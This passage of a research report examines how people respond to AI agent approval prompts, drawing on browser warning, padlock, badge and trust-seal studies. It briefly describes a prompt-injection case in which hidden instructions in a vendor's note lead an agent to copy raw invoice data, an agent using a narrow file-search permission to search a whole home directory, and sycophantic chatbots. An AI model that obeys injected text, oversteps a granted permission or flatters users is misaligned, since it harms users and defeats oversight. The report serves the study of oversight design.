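| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About two-thirds | 59% for one command |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest. This is plausible, because someone who has just seen several suspicious requests has a reason to read the next one. Bad requests are rare in real work, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, so the higher figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use. But the tests also differed in participants, tasks and wording, and none varied only the frequency of bad requests.

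The experiments also differed in what they counted as a bad request. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as a failure to stop the agent because nobody had asked for the call, but many users would be glad of it. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was traveling.

Some players in the game who caught every threat also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, presumably because it begins with `rm -rf`, which deletes files and folders without a confirmation prompt.

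They also approved dangerous commands that looked ordinary. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs the project's script named "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script.

Even a careful reader sometimes can't tell from a command alone whether it is dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the same command in a harmless workspace and a dangerous one. The workspaces differ in the files that the command will use. When AI reviewers judged only the text of such commands, they blocked both the dangerous ones and their safe counterparts.

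Hossain and colleagues tested how much people are affected by missing information. In one of their scenarios, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

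Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 43.3% when they saw its exact details. Approvals fell to 32.5% when participants could also see the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. A fourth version used the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, and approvals fell to 24.2%. The last drop could be due to chance, and each version had only 20 participants, all unpaid volunteers.

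The extra information in the fourth version raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds, and lowered approval of safe requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. Still, the results suggest that many wrong approvals happen because the prompt leaves out information, not only because users are careless. Missing information is less likely to explain Anthropic's result, because the company describes its swapped commands as clearly dangerous.

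### Asking the agent to stop asking

Many users respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The 62% covers choices ranging from always allowing one test command, which removes a prompt that would almost always be pointless, to skipping all checks, which removes nearly every chance to intervene. The broad rules are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

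It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of all these users who had effectively let the agent run any shell command without approval is nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

The same habit exists elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One had given standing approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. In its March release notes for Copilot, GitHub (2026) lists "Bypass Approvals" as one of three permission levels that users can choose for a session.

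A standing permission can also cover far more than the user had in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who chooses to always allow a file search tool so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder. The agent later searches the user's whole home directory under the same permission, and no prompt appears.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the user got a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. People don't report uneventful sessions, so these numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is.

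Yan had a separate group of 35 people set rules before the prompts began, which might be safer because they could decide calmly. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions would still be made at prompts.

This group stopped about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who were asked to approve every action. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The participants approved the other 133 themselves when the agent asked. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

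## Do browser warnings that interrupt change what people do?

Yes, some of them stop most people. In a 2013 field study, users bypassed fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and Chrome. They bypassed about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but a redesign the following year raised the share of people who turned back from 37% to 62%. This is stronger evidence about behavior than the agent experiments because it covers millions of people using their own computers. But browser warnings have two advantages over most warnings on agents: they are rare, and the safe response is nearly always to leave the page.

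Browsers interrupt people with three main kinds of warning. A malware warning means the site could infect the computer. A phishing warning means the site is impersonating another one, usually to steal passwords. A certificate warning means the browser can't confirm it has a private connection to the real site, because something is wrong with the site's certificate, a digital document that proves its identity. In modern browsers the warning fills the window, and the user can usually go back or continue.

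### Early laboratory studies

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared warnings that interrupted with one that mostly didn't. Sixty people came to a laboratory for what they were told was a shopping study. They used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a fake email from that company, threatening to cancel the order unless the participant followed a link. The link led to a copy of the company's login page. Depending on the browser, the participant then got one of three phishing warnings or none.

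| Warning | Participants | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupting | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupting | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It was a small pop-up that could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had already started typing, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once, and two of them never saw it. It also offered no choices and didn't recommend what to do, so the lack of interruption was only one of its weaknesses. With just ten people in the group, the experiment couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

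The two interrupting warnings also had very different results. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked like its certificate warning, which people often saw on harmless sites. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 20% of the Firefox group. People who recognized a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Another "figured it couldn't be that bad" after noticing that the browser still offered a way to continue.

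Egelman and colleagues grouped people by the browser they already used, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. They found no significant differences in age, gender or time spent online.

Certificate warnings did worse in the laboratory. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues had 100 people look up information on websites, including their own bank's. When a certificate warning appeared on the bank's site, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued anyway, compared with 55% using Firefox 3, which made the warning harder to bypass. Slightly more people continued to a university library's site, where less was at stake: 95% with Firefox 2, 100% with Internet Explorer 7 and 60% with Firefox 3. Yet in a survey of 409 people about the same warnings, fewer than half said they would continue.

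### How the laboratory raised clickthrough

In *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies* (2011), Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated the laboratory study with a more representative group. Clickthrough on the bank's site was again high, at 80% with Firefox 3.5 and 72% with Internet Explorer 7. But when asked why they had continued, 46% said they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated the clickthrough rates in both studies.

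A 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They showed 57 people a certificate warning on a bank's login page. Some participants used their own passwords, and others played a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of the people using their own passwords did. Someone with a fake password has nothing to lose, and presumably trusts the researchers not to let anything bad happen.

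Clickthrough isn't always high in lab studies. In one, Firefox's phishing warning stopped all 20 people who saw it. But the testers in Anthropic's swapped-command test, like lab participants, had little at stake, which might have raised their 86% approval rate.

### What people did on their own computers

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied what people do outside the laboratory by counting responses to 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013. The data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics.

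| Warning | Clickthrough in Firefox | Clickthrough in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users therefore heeded five of the six types of warning most of the time. The exception, Chrome's certificate warning, was by far the most common, accounting for 16.7 million of the 25.4 million warnings. Multiplying the rates in the table by the number of warnings of each type shows that people bypassed roughly half of all the warnings in the study. Firefox's certificate figure is the least reliable because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser.

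People decided quickly. Among Chrome users who bypassed a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

But how often people clicked through depended on the warning. In Chrome, they bypassed 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an unrecognized issuer and 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate is more surprising because the site used to work. Warnings about unrecognized issuers were also the most common, and people clicked through them fastest, which is consistent with habituation.

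Technical skill didn't reliably make users heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt used Linux, an operating system popular with technical people, as a rough sign of skill. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, where Linux users bypassed 13.9% and Windows users 23.5%. Skilled users may trust their own judgment more, but an operating system is a weak measure of skill.

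### Why some warnings worked better than others

False alarms probably explain much of the difference between certificate warnings and the other two types. Both browsers get their malware and phishing warnings from Google's Safe Browsing list, which is very rarely wrong. Certificate warnings often appear because a website's owner has set up the server badly or a Wi-Fi network requires a login. Earlier research found false certificate warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used encrypted connections. People who bypass a certificate warning may therefore be making a reasonable guess that it is a false alarm.

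Misconfigured sites cause false alarms in both browsers, so false alarms don't explain why Chrome users bypassed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Part of the difference comes from how the browsers handled repeat visits. After someone bypassed a certificate warning, Firefox by default didn't warn them about that certificate again, while Chrome warned them on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and bypasses one, a clickthrough rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person sees ten warnings and bypasses nine, a rate of 90%.

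A browser that remembers a user's decision about a warning avoids repeating false alarms, but it can also make one mistake permanent. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt found that eight major browsers had four different policies for remembering these decisions. They tested six policies over several months and found substantial differences between them. Developers of coding agents face the same tradeoff when they offer a "don't ask again" option.

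Chrome also blocked some sites outright when their certificates failed, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. About 20% of its certificate warnings offered no way to continue, compared with 1% in Firefox. The clickthrough rate excludes these warnings. People would probably have been most careful on these sites, so excluding the warnings makes Chrome's users look less careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

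Design was another possible cause. Firefox's warning showed a policeman, had the word "untrusted" in its title, and took three clicks to bypass, compared with one for Chrome's. But the number of clicks can't be the whole explanation, because people bypassed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took more clicks.

### Pictures, extra steps and style

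In August 2013, Google tested the effect of warning design by randomly assigning Chrome users to one of seven certificate warnings. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 130,754 warnings over ten days. SSL is an older name for the technology that encrypts web connections.

| Warning tested in Chrome | Clickthrough |
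|---|---|
| Standard Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| Standard warning with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Standard warning with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Standard warning with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning in Google's style | 55.8% |

The pictures made almost no difference. The researchers had expected a face looking at the user to make people more careful, but only the picture of a criminal lowered clickthrough, by 1.4 points. Adding a red traffic light to a full-page warning didn't help either. This is a reason not to expect much from adding a red light to an existing alert, though it doesn't show how well one would work alone.

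Copying Firefox's design did lower clickthrough, by about 12 points. The real Firefox warning also had a final pop-up, where about 15% of the people who reached it turned back. Allowing for that, Felt and colleagues attribute 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers to design, or about a third to a half.

The replica of Firefox's warning required two clicks to continue, and 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. This suggests that an extra click doesn't change the minds of people who have already decided to continue. But the 98% figure excludes people who turned back because they didn't see a way to continue, so it can't show whether hiding that option matters.

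### The 2014 redesign

Google then rewrote and redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The old text described a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system." The new title was "Your connection is not private", and the text below warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The new text scored at about a sixth-grade reading level, down from eleventh.

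The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button. To continue, the user had to click "Advanced" and then a plain gray link. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues call this approach "opinionated design" in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), because the layout promotes one choice even to people who don't read the text.

The researchers tested the wording and the design separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition. Users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings and 32.1% of those with the new wording in the old design, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They heeded 58.3% of the warnings that had both the new wording and the new design. A yellow background, which the team had expected to attract more attention, lowered that rate to 53.3%.

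The improvement lasted after Google released the new warning in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old version to 62% after the release, and was still 61% about four months later. Each figure covers more than 20 million warnings. Novelty can't fully explain the increase, though most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so few had much chance to get used to the new one.

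Felt and colleagues changed the colors, the buttons and the visibility of the unsafe option together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. They also couldn't tell how many people wanted to continue but didn't realize they could. They searched Chrome's help site and found no complaints about the hidden link, but people who don't know the link exists are unlikely to complain about it.

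It is also unclear how much harm the redesign prevented, because Chrome didn't record whether each warning came from an attack or a false alarm. If most were false alarms, most of the extra people who turned back were giving up on harmless sites. Felt and colleagues accept this because users can rarely tell an attack from a false alarm, but people might soon turn off a warning on an agent if it stopped as much useful work.

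### Obeying a warning without understanding it

The redesign did much less for comprehension. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short online questions about the text of five browser warnings. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or might have their email read by a hacker. The second answer is correct, because a certificate warning is about the connection. Of the people shown Chrome's old text, 37.7% answered correctly, compared with 49.2% of those shown the new text and the 50% expected from guessing.

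Another question was what information a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. With the new text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their computer and movies they had watched. People did better at judging when an attack was likely. They correctly rated the risk as higher for online banking than for watching movies. Banks rarely misconfigure their sites, so a warning on one is more likely to mean an attack.

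Adherence rose a lot in the field experiment, but a different group of people answered these questions poorly, which suggests that many people turned back without understanding why. In Egelman and colleagues' experiment, two people closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link in the email again, four or five times. They thought the website was broken. The warning still protected them, because closing it also closed the fake site.

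Among people who heeded a warning and left the fake site, 32% believed that their orders would now be canceled. They accepted that the website was dangerous but still believed the email that had sent them there.

A browser can protect confused people because the same response is safe almost every time. An agent's link dialog could work similarly, since leaving an unfamiliar address unopened rarely does damage. But in the hidden deadline example, the safe response is to go back and read the inbox, so a bright button would need to take the user there.

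### Trusted sites and other reasons to continue

People are more likely to bypass a malware warning about a site they know. In *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analyzed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014. Users bypassed 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about new sites. The true gap may be larger, because the study counted a familiar site as new if the user had cleared their history or had visited the site only on another device.

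In a separate survey, Almuhimedi and colleagues asked 1,397 people how they would respond to warnings in hypothetical situations. People said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realize that attackers can break into reputable sites or put malicious code in their advertisements. The same reasoning would be risky with agents, because a prompt injection can arrive through a user's own inbox.

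Familiarity didn't always make people ignore warnings, though. Daily clickthrough rates ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% on familiar sites, compared with 9.3% to 17.2% on new sites. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network triggered malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News, and some news outlets told people to heed them. Chrome's overall clickthrough rate for malware warnings fell from 15% to 8%, then returned to 15% when the warnings disappeared from those sites. Almuhimedi and colleagues suspect that news coverage and word of mouth affect what people do, but one incident can't establish that.

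Google doesn't block malware sites outright, even though its warnings are so rarely wrong. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that if it did, a determined user might turn off the protection altogether or open the site in a browser that doesn't block it. Many Claude Code users skip permission checks, which suggests that this concern applies to agents too.

For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had seen a warning, to learn why they heeded or bypassed it. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and no single problem dominated. The results don't support the idea that people mostly ignore warnings out of habit. Reeder and colleagues conclude that further progress will require fixing a range of smaller misunderstandings.

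This is evidence that users aren't simply careless, but people who dismiss a warning automatically may not know they did so, and may come up with a reason only when surveyed. Brain imaging and eye tracking can detect a loss of attention that people don't report.

People also often seem to have reasons for how they respond to Chrome's permission prompts, which ask whether a website may do things like use their location or send notifications. Harbach's more recent *Websites Need Your Permission Too* combined 28 days of data from more than 100 million Chrome installations with survey answers from 25,706 users. People ignored or dismissed location and notification requests more often than other kinds, and most survey respondents gave a rational reason for their decision. These prompts are more like an agent's approval prompts than malware warnings are, because most requests aren't attacks. But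 ignoring a permission prompt is usually safe, since the website doesn't get the permission.

### Keeping warnings rare

Google's more recent plans for Chrome show how much work it can take to add a warning without overwhelming people. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. Without encryption, an attacker on the network can redirect the user to a malicious page. Google had offered the warning as an optional setting since 2022. It planned to turn the warning on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing, and then for everyone with Chrome 154 in October 2026.

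By 2025, more than 95% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS on most operating systems, but warning about all the rest would still have been disruptive. Thompson and colleagues say it would have meant a warning on about one page visit in 50. At that rate, someone who opened 100 pages a day would see about two warnings a day.

Google reduced the number of warnings people see. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for a site that the user visits regularly, and by default it doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. An attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit those. Google also asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to switch to HTTPS before the change, which would remove some warnings.

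Warnings were rare when Google tried the setting on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people continued past the warning, so these figures don't show whether it changes behavior.

Few agents that ask for approval interrupt users this rarely. Some of Anthropic's testers reached 50 approval prompts in a single coding session, about as many interruptions as this warning would give the median Chrome user in a year.

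## Do padlocks and badges inform people or falsely reassure them?

Padlocks and badges inform few people and probably reassure some falsely, although the evidence for false reassurance is stronger in surveys than in everyday browsing. In 2019, Google hid a badge showing the website owner's name from some Chrome users, and those users' behavior barely changed. Yet in a later survey, 89% of people misunderstood the padlock, and people were far less likely to say they would buy from a shop that lacked it. Google has since removed both marks from Chrome's address bar.

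### What the padlock and the badge certified

The padlock meant that the browser had a private HTTPS connection to the address shown beside it, not that the website was honest. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues) explains that people used to see HTTPS as a sign of a trustworthy site because typical phishing sites couldn't easily get a certificate. Certificates later became cheap and easy to get, and malicious sites with HTTPS became common.

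If someone clicked past a malware warning, most browsers went back to showing the site's usual neutral or positive icon, which could be a padlock. UC Browser for iOS always showed a green shield, even when the connection wasn't encrypted.

The Extended Validation badge was meant to show which company ran a website. To get it, a company paid extra and spent days or weeks proving its legal identity to a certificate authority, an organization that issues certificates. Chrome then displayed the company's legal name and country next to the address. A criminal who copied PayPal's website shouldn't have been able to get a certificate in PayPal's name, so people were supposed to spot the copy by noticing that the badge was missing.

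The badge also didn't certify good behavior. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton et al., 2019) describes a researcher who got a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments company and got a certificate in that name. Even legitimate names could be confusing, as when the personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

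### Hiding the badge from Chrome users

Google tested the badge from January 15 to 28, 2019. It hid the badge, but not the padlock, from 1% of people using the stable version of Chrome, the one most people have, and compared them with another 1% who still saw the badge. Each group had millions of users.

The websites were genuine, but each looked to users like a perfect copy without the real site's badge. If people relied on the badge, some should have left or entered less information.

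| Behavior on sites with the certificate | Badge shown | Badge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all page visits that were to these sites | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits ended with Back or Forward | 3.61% | 3.61% |
| Pages reloaded | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
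| Saved credit card suggestions accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Time spent on the pages didn't differ significantly either. The result for forms is especially precise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.30 to +0.37 percentage points, so hiding the badge had at most a tiny effect on how often people submitted information.

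The exception was clicks on the badge itself, which opened a panel with details about the site. People opened this panel far more often when the badge was visible, but they seldom did anything there, such as inspecting the certificate. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people clicked the large badge by accident or out of curiosity, but they couldn't tell which. Neither explanation means that people used the badge to make security decisions.

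The badge may also have affected visits to individual websites. At one of the 20 most popular sites with the certificate, people without the badge made 14.3 visits on average, compared with 18.6 for people with it. Visits were also lower without the badge at four other sites, though those differences weren't significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers couldn't adjust these counts for how much each person browsed overall, so if the group without the badge happened to browse less, it could have made fewer visits to several sites even if the badge had no effect.

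The experiment didn't cover an attack from an obviously wrong address. Someone on a fake PayPal page might notice the missing badge, check the address and realize the page was fake. The experiment also couldn't detect subtler caution, such as entering a throwaway password. And it hid the badge on every site, whereas in a real attack the badge would be missing from only one, which might be easier to notice.

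Given these gaps, the badge could still have some benefit. But the experiment did simulate the attack in which the badge should have mattered most, because the address also looks right and the user has little else to go on.

### Fourteen versions, no clear improvement

Thompson and colleagues also used online surveys to test 14 versions of the badge and the address display, including designs already in use. None significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in.

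Five versions tested the duplicate company name trick. Participants saw a login page for PayPal in the United States or HSBC in the United Kingdom. The badge showed the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At least 79% of participants felt somewhat or very comfortable with each version, and no more than 8% mentioned an odd country code. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

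Two more versions compared Safari's old badge, which showed the company's name, with a newer design that showed the site's address in green. The other seven changed how Chrome displayed the address of a fake Google login page, accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The page belonged to tinyurl.com, because the end of that address shows who controls the site. Six of the seven versions used color or layout to emphasize the end of the address.

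Across all seven, 85% of people still identified the site as Google, and only 13% correctly identified it from the address. One person who felt very comfortable logging in explained, "Because the URL looks like a Google page should."

Each version had only about 115 to 150 participants per country, so the surveys could have missed small improvements. But asking people how comfortable they feel about logging in makes them think about security, so Thompson and colleagues expect the badge to have even less influence in everyday browsing.

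### What people think the padlock means

The padlock was more familiar than the badge, and people had stronger beliefs about it. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers*. Participants saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon like those used for settings, or no icon beside the address. They rated how trustworthy the shop seemed and how likely they were to continue with an order.

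At the end, participants chose the padlock's meanings from a list. Only 11% chose a secure connection and nothing else, so the researchers counted the other 89% as having misconceptions. That 89% is made up of the 59% of participants who knew that the connection was secure but expected other protection too, and the 30% who didn't choose a secure connection at all.

The 89% may also overstate the problem, because one of the extra meanings was "the website is secure", which some people might have taken to mean that the connection is secure. Phishing sites can have padlocks too, so it is more worrying that 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data.

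The icon had a large effect on what people said they would do. The "about 63%" in this table is calculated from the other figures.

| Icon beside the address | Would probably continue | Among people who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 21% | About 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 61% |

Nearly all of the difference came from people who mentioned the padlock or its absence when explaining their judgment. They made up 44% of the group who saw a padlock and about a quarter of each of the other groups. People who mention a padlock may differ from other people in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests the padlock mattered a lot to a minority and very little to the rest.

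Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misread it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This is consistent with false reassurance, but it is only a correlation.

Participants then read in Chrome's site information panel that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed the missing padlock, the share willing to continue rose from 17% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that browsers should make this panel easy to find. But its accurate statement about the connection also persuaded people to buy from a shop whose honesty they couldn't judge. Clearer wording alone may therefore not prevent false reassurance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, warnings also often increased trust among people who had missed an attack.

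### How a survey can find a large effect when a field test doesn't

Removing the padlock lowered willingness to buy by 24 percentage points in the survey, but hiding the badge changed almost nothing in the field. This may be partly because people could still see the padlock when the badge was hidden. Many were also probably using websites they already knew.

But people have also ignored a missing padlock while carrying out a task. Felt and colleagues note that in Schechter and colleagues' laboratory experiment, nobody withheld their password when the bank's login page didn't use HTTPS.

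Attention probably explains much of the difference. Survey participants had to judge whether a shop was trustworthy, so they looked for evidence. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people rarely think about the padlock while browsing and may not consciously decide whether to trust a site. Real shoppers also want to finish their purchase.

The effect of removing an icon depends roughly on two things:

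change in behavior = share of people who think about the icon × change among those people

In the survey, willingness to buy was 89% among people who mentioned the padlock and 17% among people who mentioned its absence, a difference of 72 percentage points. If a third of people think about the icon, removing it lowers overall willingness by 24 points, as in the survey. If only one person in 200 thinks about it during a real visit, the same 72-point difference lowers overall willingness by 0.36 points. Even an experiment as large as Google's might not detect a drop that small.

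The figure of one in 200 is only an illustration, but it shows how the survey and the field experiment can be consistent. People can sincerely say that a badge matters to them and still rarely look at it.

A similar difference appeared in an experiment with AI chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a sycophantic AI, one that tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The 2,610 participants included a group who saw no label. The two more explicit labels slightly lowered trust in the AI, by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. The third label, which only disclosed that the system was an AI, didn't significantly change perceptions.

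### Does HTTPS make phishing more successful?

If people take the padlock as proof that a site is honest, more of them should fall for a phishing page when it uses HTTPS. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* with 266 IT staff at a university in March 2018. Staff received a fake security alert telling them to log in or lose network access for their device. The link led to a copy of the university's login page, randomly served with or without HTTPS.

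Among people known to have opened the email, 72% visited the HTTPS page and 60% visited the page without HTTPS. Of those visitors, 68% (32 of 47) entered their login details on the HTTPS page, compared with 56% (25 of 45) on the other page. Both rates were higher for the HTTPS page, as we would expect if HTTPS falsely reassured people, but neither difference is statistically significant.

The difference is smaller when the comparison includes everyone who received an email, except people who seemed to have recognized the exercise. In the HTTPS group, 25.6% (32 of 125) entered their details, compared with 20.5% (25 of 122) in the other group. This comparison is probably fairer, because the researchers counted an email as opened only if its logo loaded, and some email programs may have blocked logos that came without HTTPS.

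The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −5 to +16 percentage points, so HTTPS might have made no difference or increased the attack's success considerably. Ma and colleagues note that most participants were technology professionals, and that HTTPS might mislead other people more.

### Seals that attracted less trustworthy websites

A badge can mislead people even when they understand what it is supposed to mean. In the 2000s, many websites displayed privacy seals from organizations such as TRUSTe, which charged them for certification. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular websites. Among the popular sites with the seal, 5.4% (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

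To decide which sites were untrustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. The company entered a new email address into each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware, software that secretly collects information.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which happens when the people or companies most eager for an offer are the ones it suits least. A dishonest site has much to gain from a sign of honesty. If getting the sign requires little checking, dishonest sites will apply for it more often than honest ones. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if:

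P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal (0.38% compared with about 0.17%). The pattern remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or forms, which gave SiteAdvisor more opportunities to find a problem.

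TRUSTe also rarely removed its seal. Edelman cites only two revocations in ten years, and TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% because it covers all members, not just the popular sites. Edelman judged past members by their later behavior, so the trend is approximate.

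TRUSTe disputed an earlier version of the findings. It replied that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first (TRUSTe, 2006). Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006) reported further objections that the method was faulty and that many of the worst offenders had already lost the seal.

The complaint about the method has some basis. SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, and a site could send users hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But Edelman argues that people took the seal as a general sign of good business practices, so a site that followed the rules but flooded them with spam would still have misled them.

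Stricter checks may prevent this problem. BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal required a more detailed evaluation, and only 3 of the 287 popular sites that had it (1.0%) were untrustworthy. That is too few sites to show that the seal identified safer ones, but Edelman found no significant sign of adverse selection. The process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the program to new applicants.

Edelman measured the quality of websites, so the study doesn't show how many people the seals misled. It does show how a badge can become worse than no evidence. A "verified" badge for agents or their add-ons could have the same problem if developers could get it without much checking.

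### When no warning looks like approval

Warnings can also falsely reassure people about anything that doesn't have one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news headlines. If people know that some false headlines have warnings, they may assume that the others have passed a check.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Participants who saw warnings gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a warning and 0.229 to those without one. The increase for headlines without a warning was small, but it was about a quarter as large as the decrease for headlines with one.

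The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, who all shared political content on social media, said whether they would consider sharing each headline.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headlines | 29.8% |
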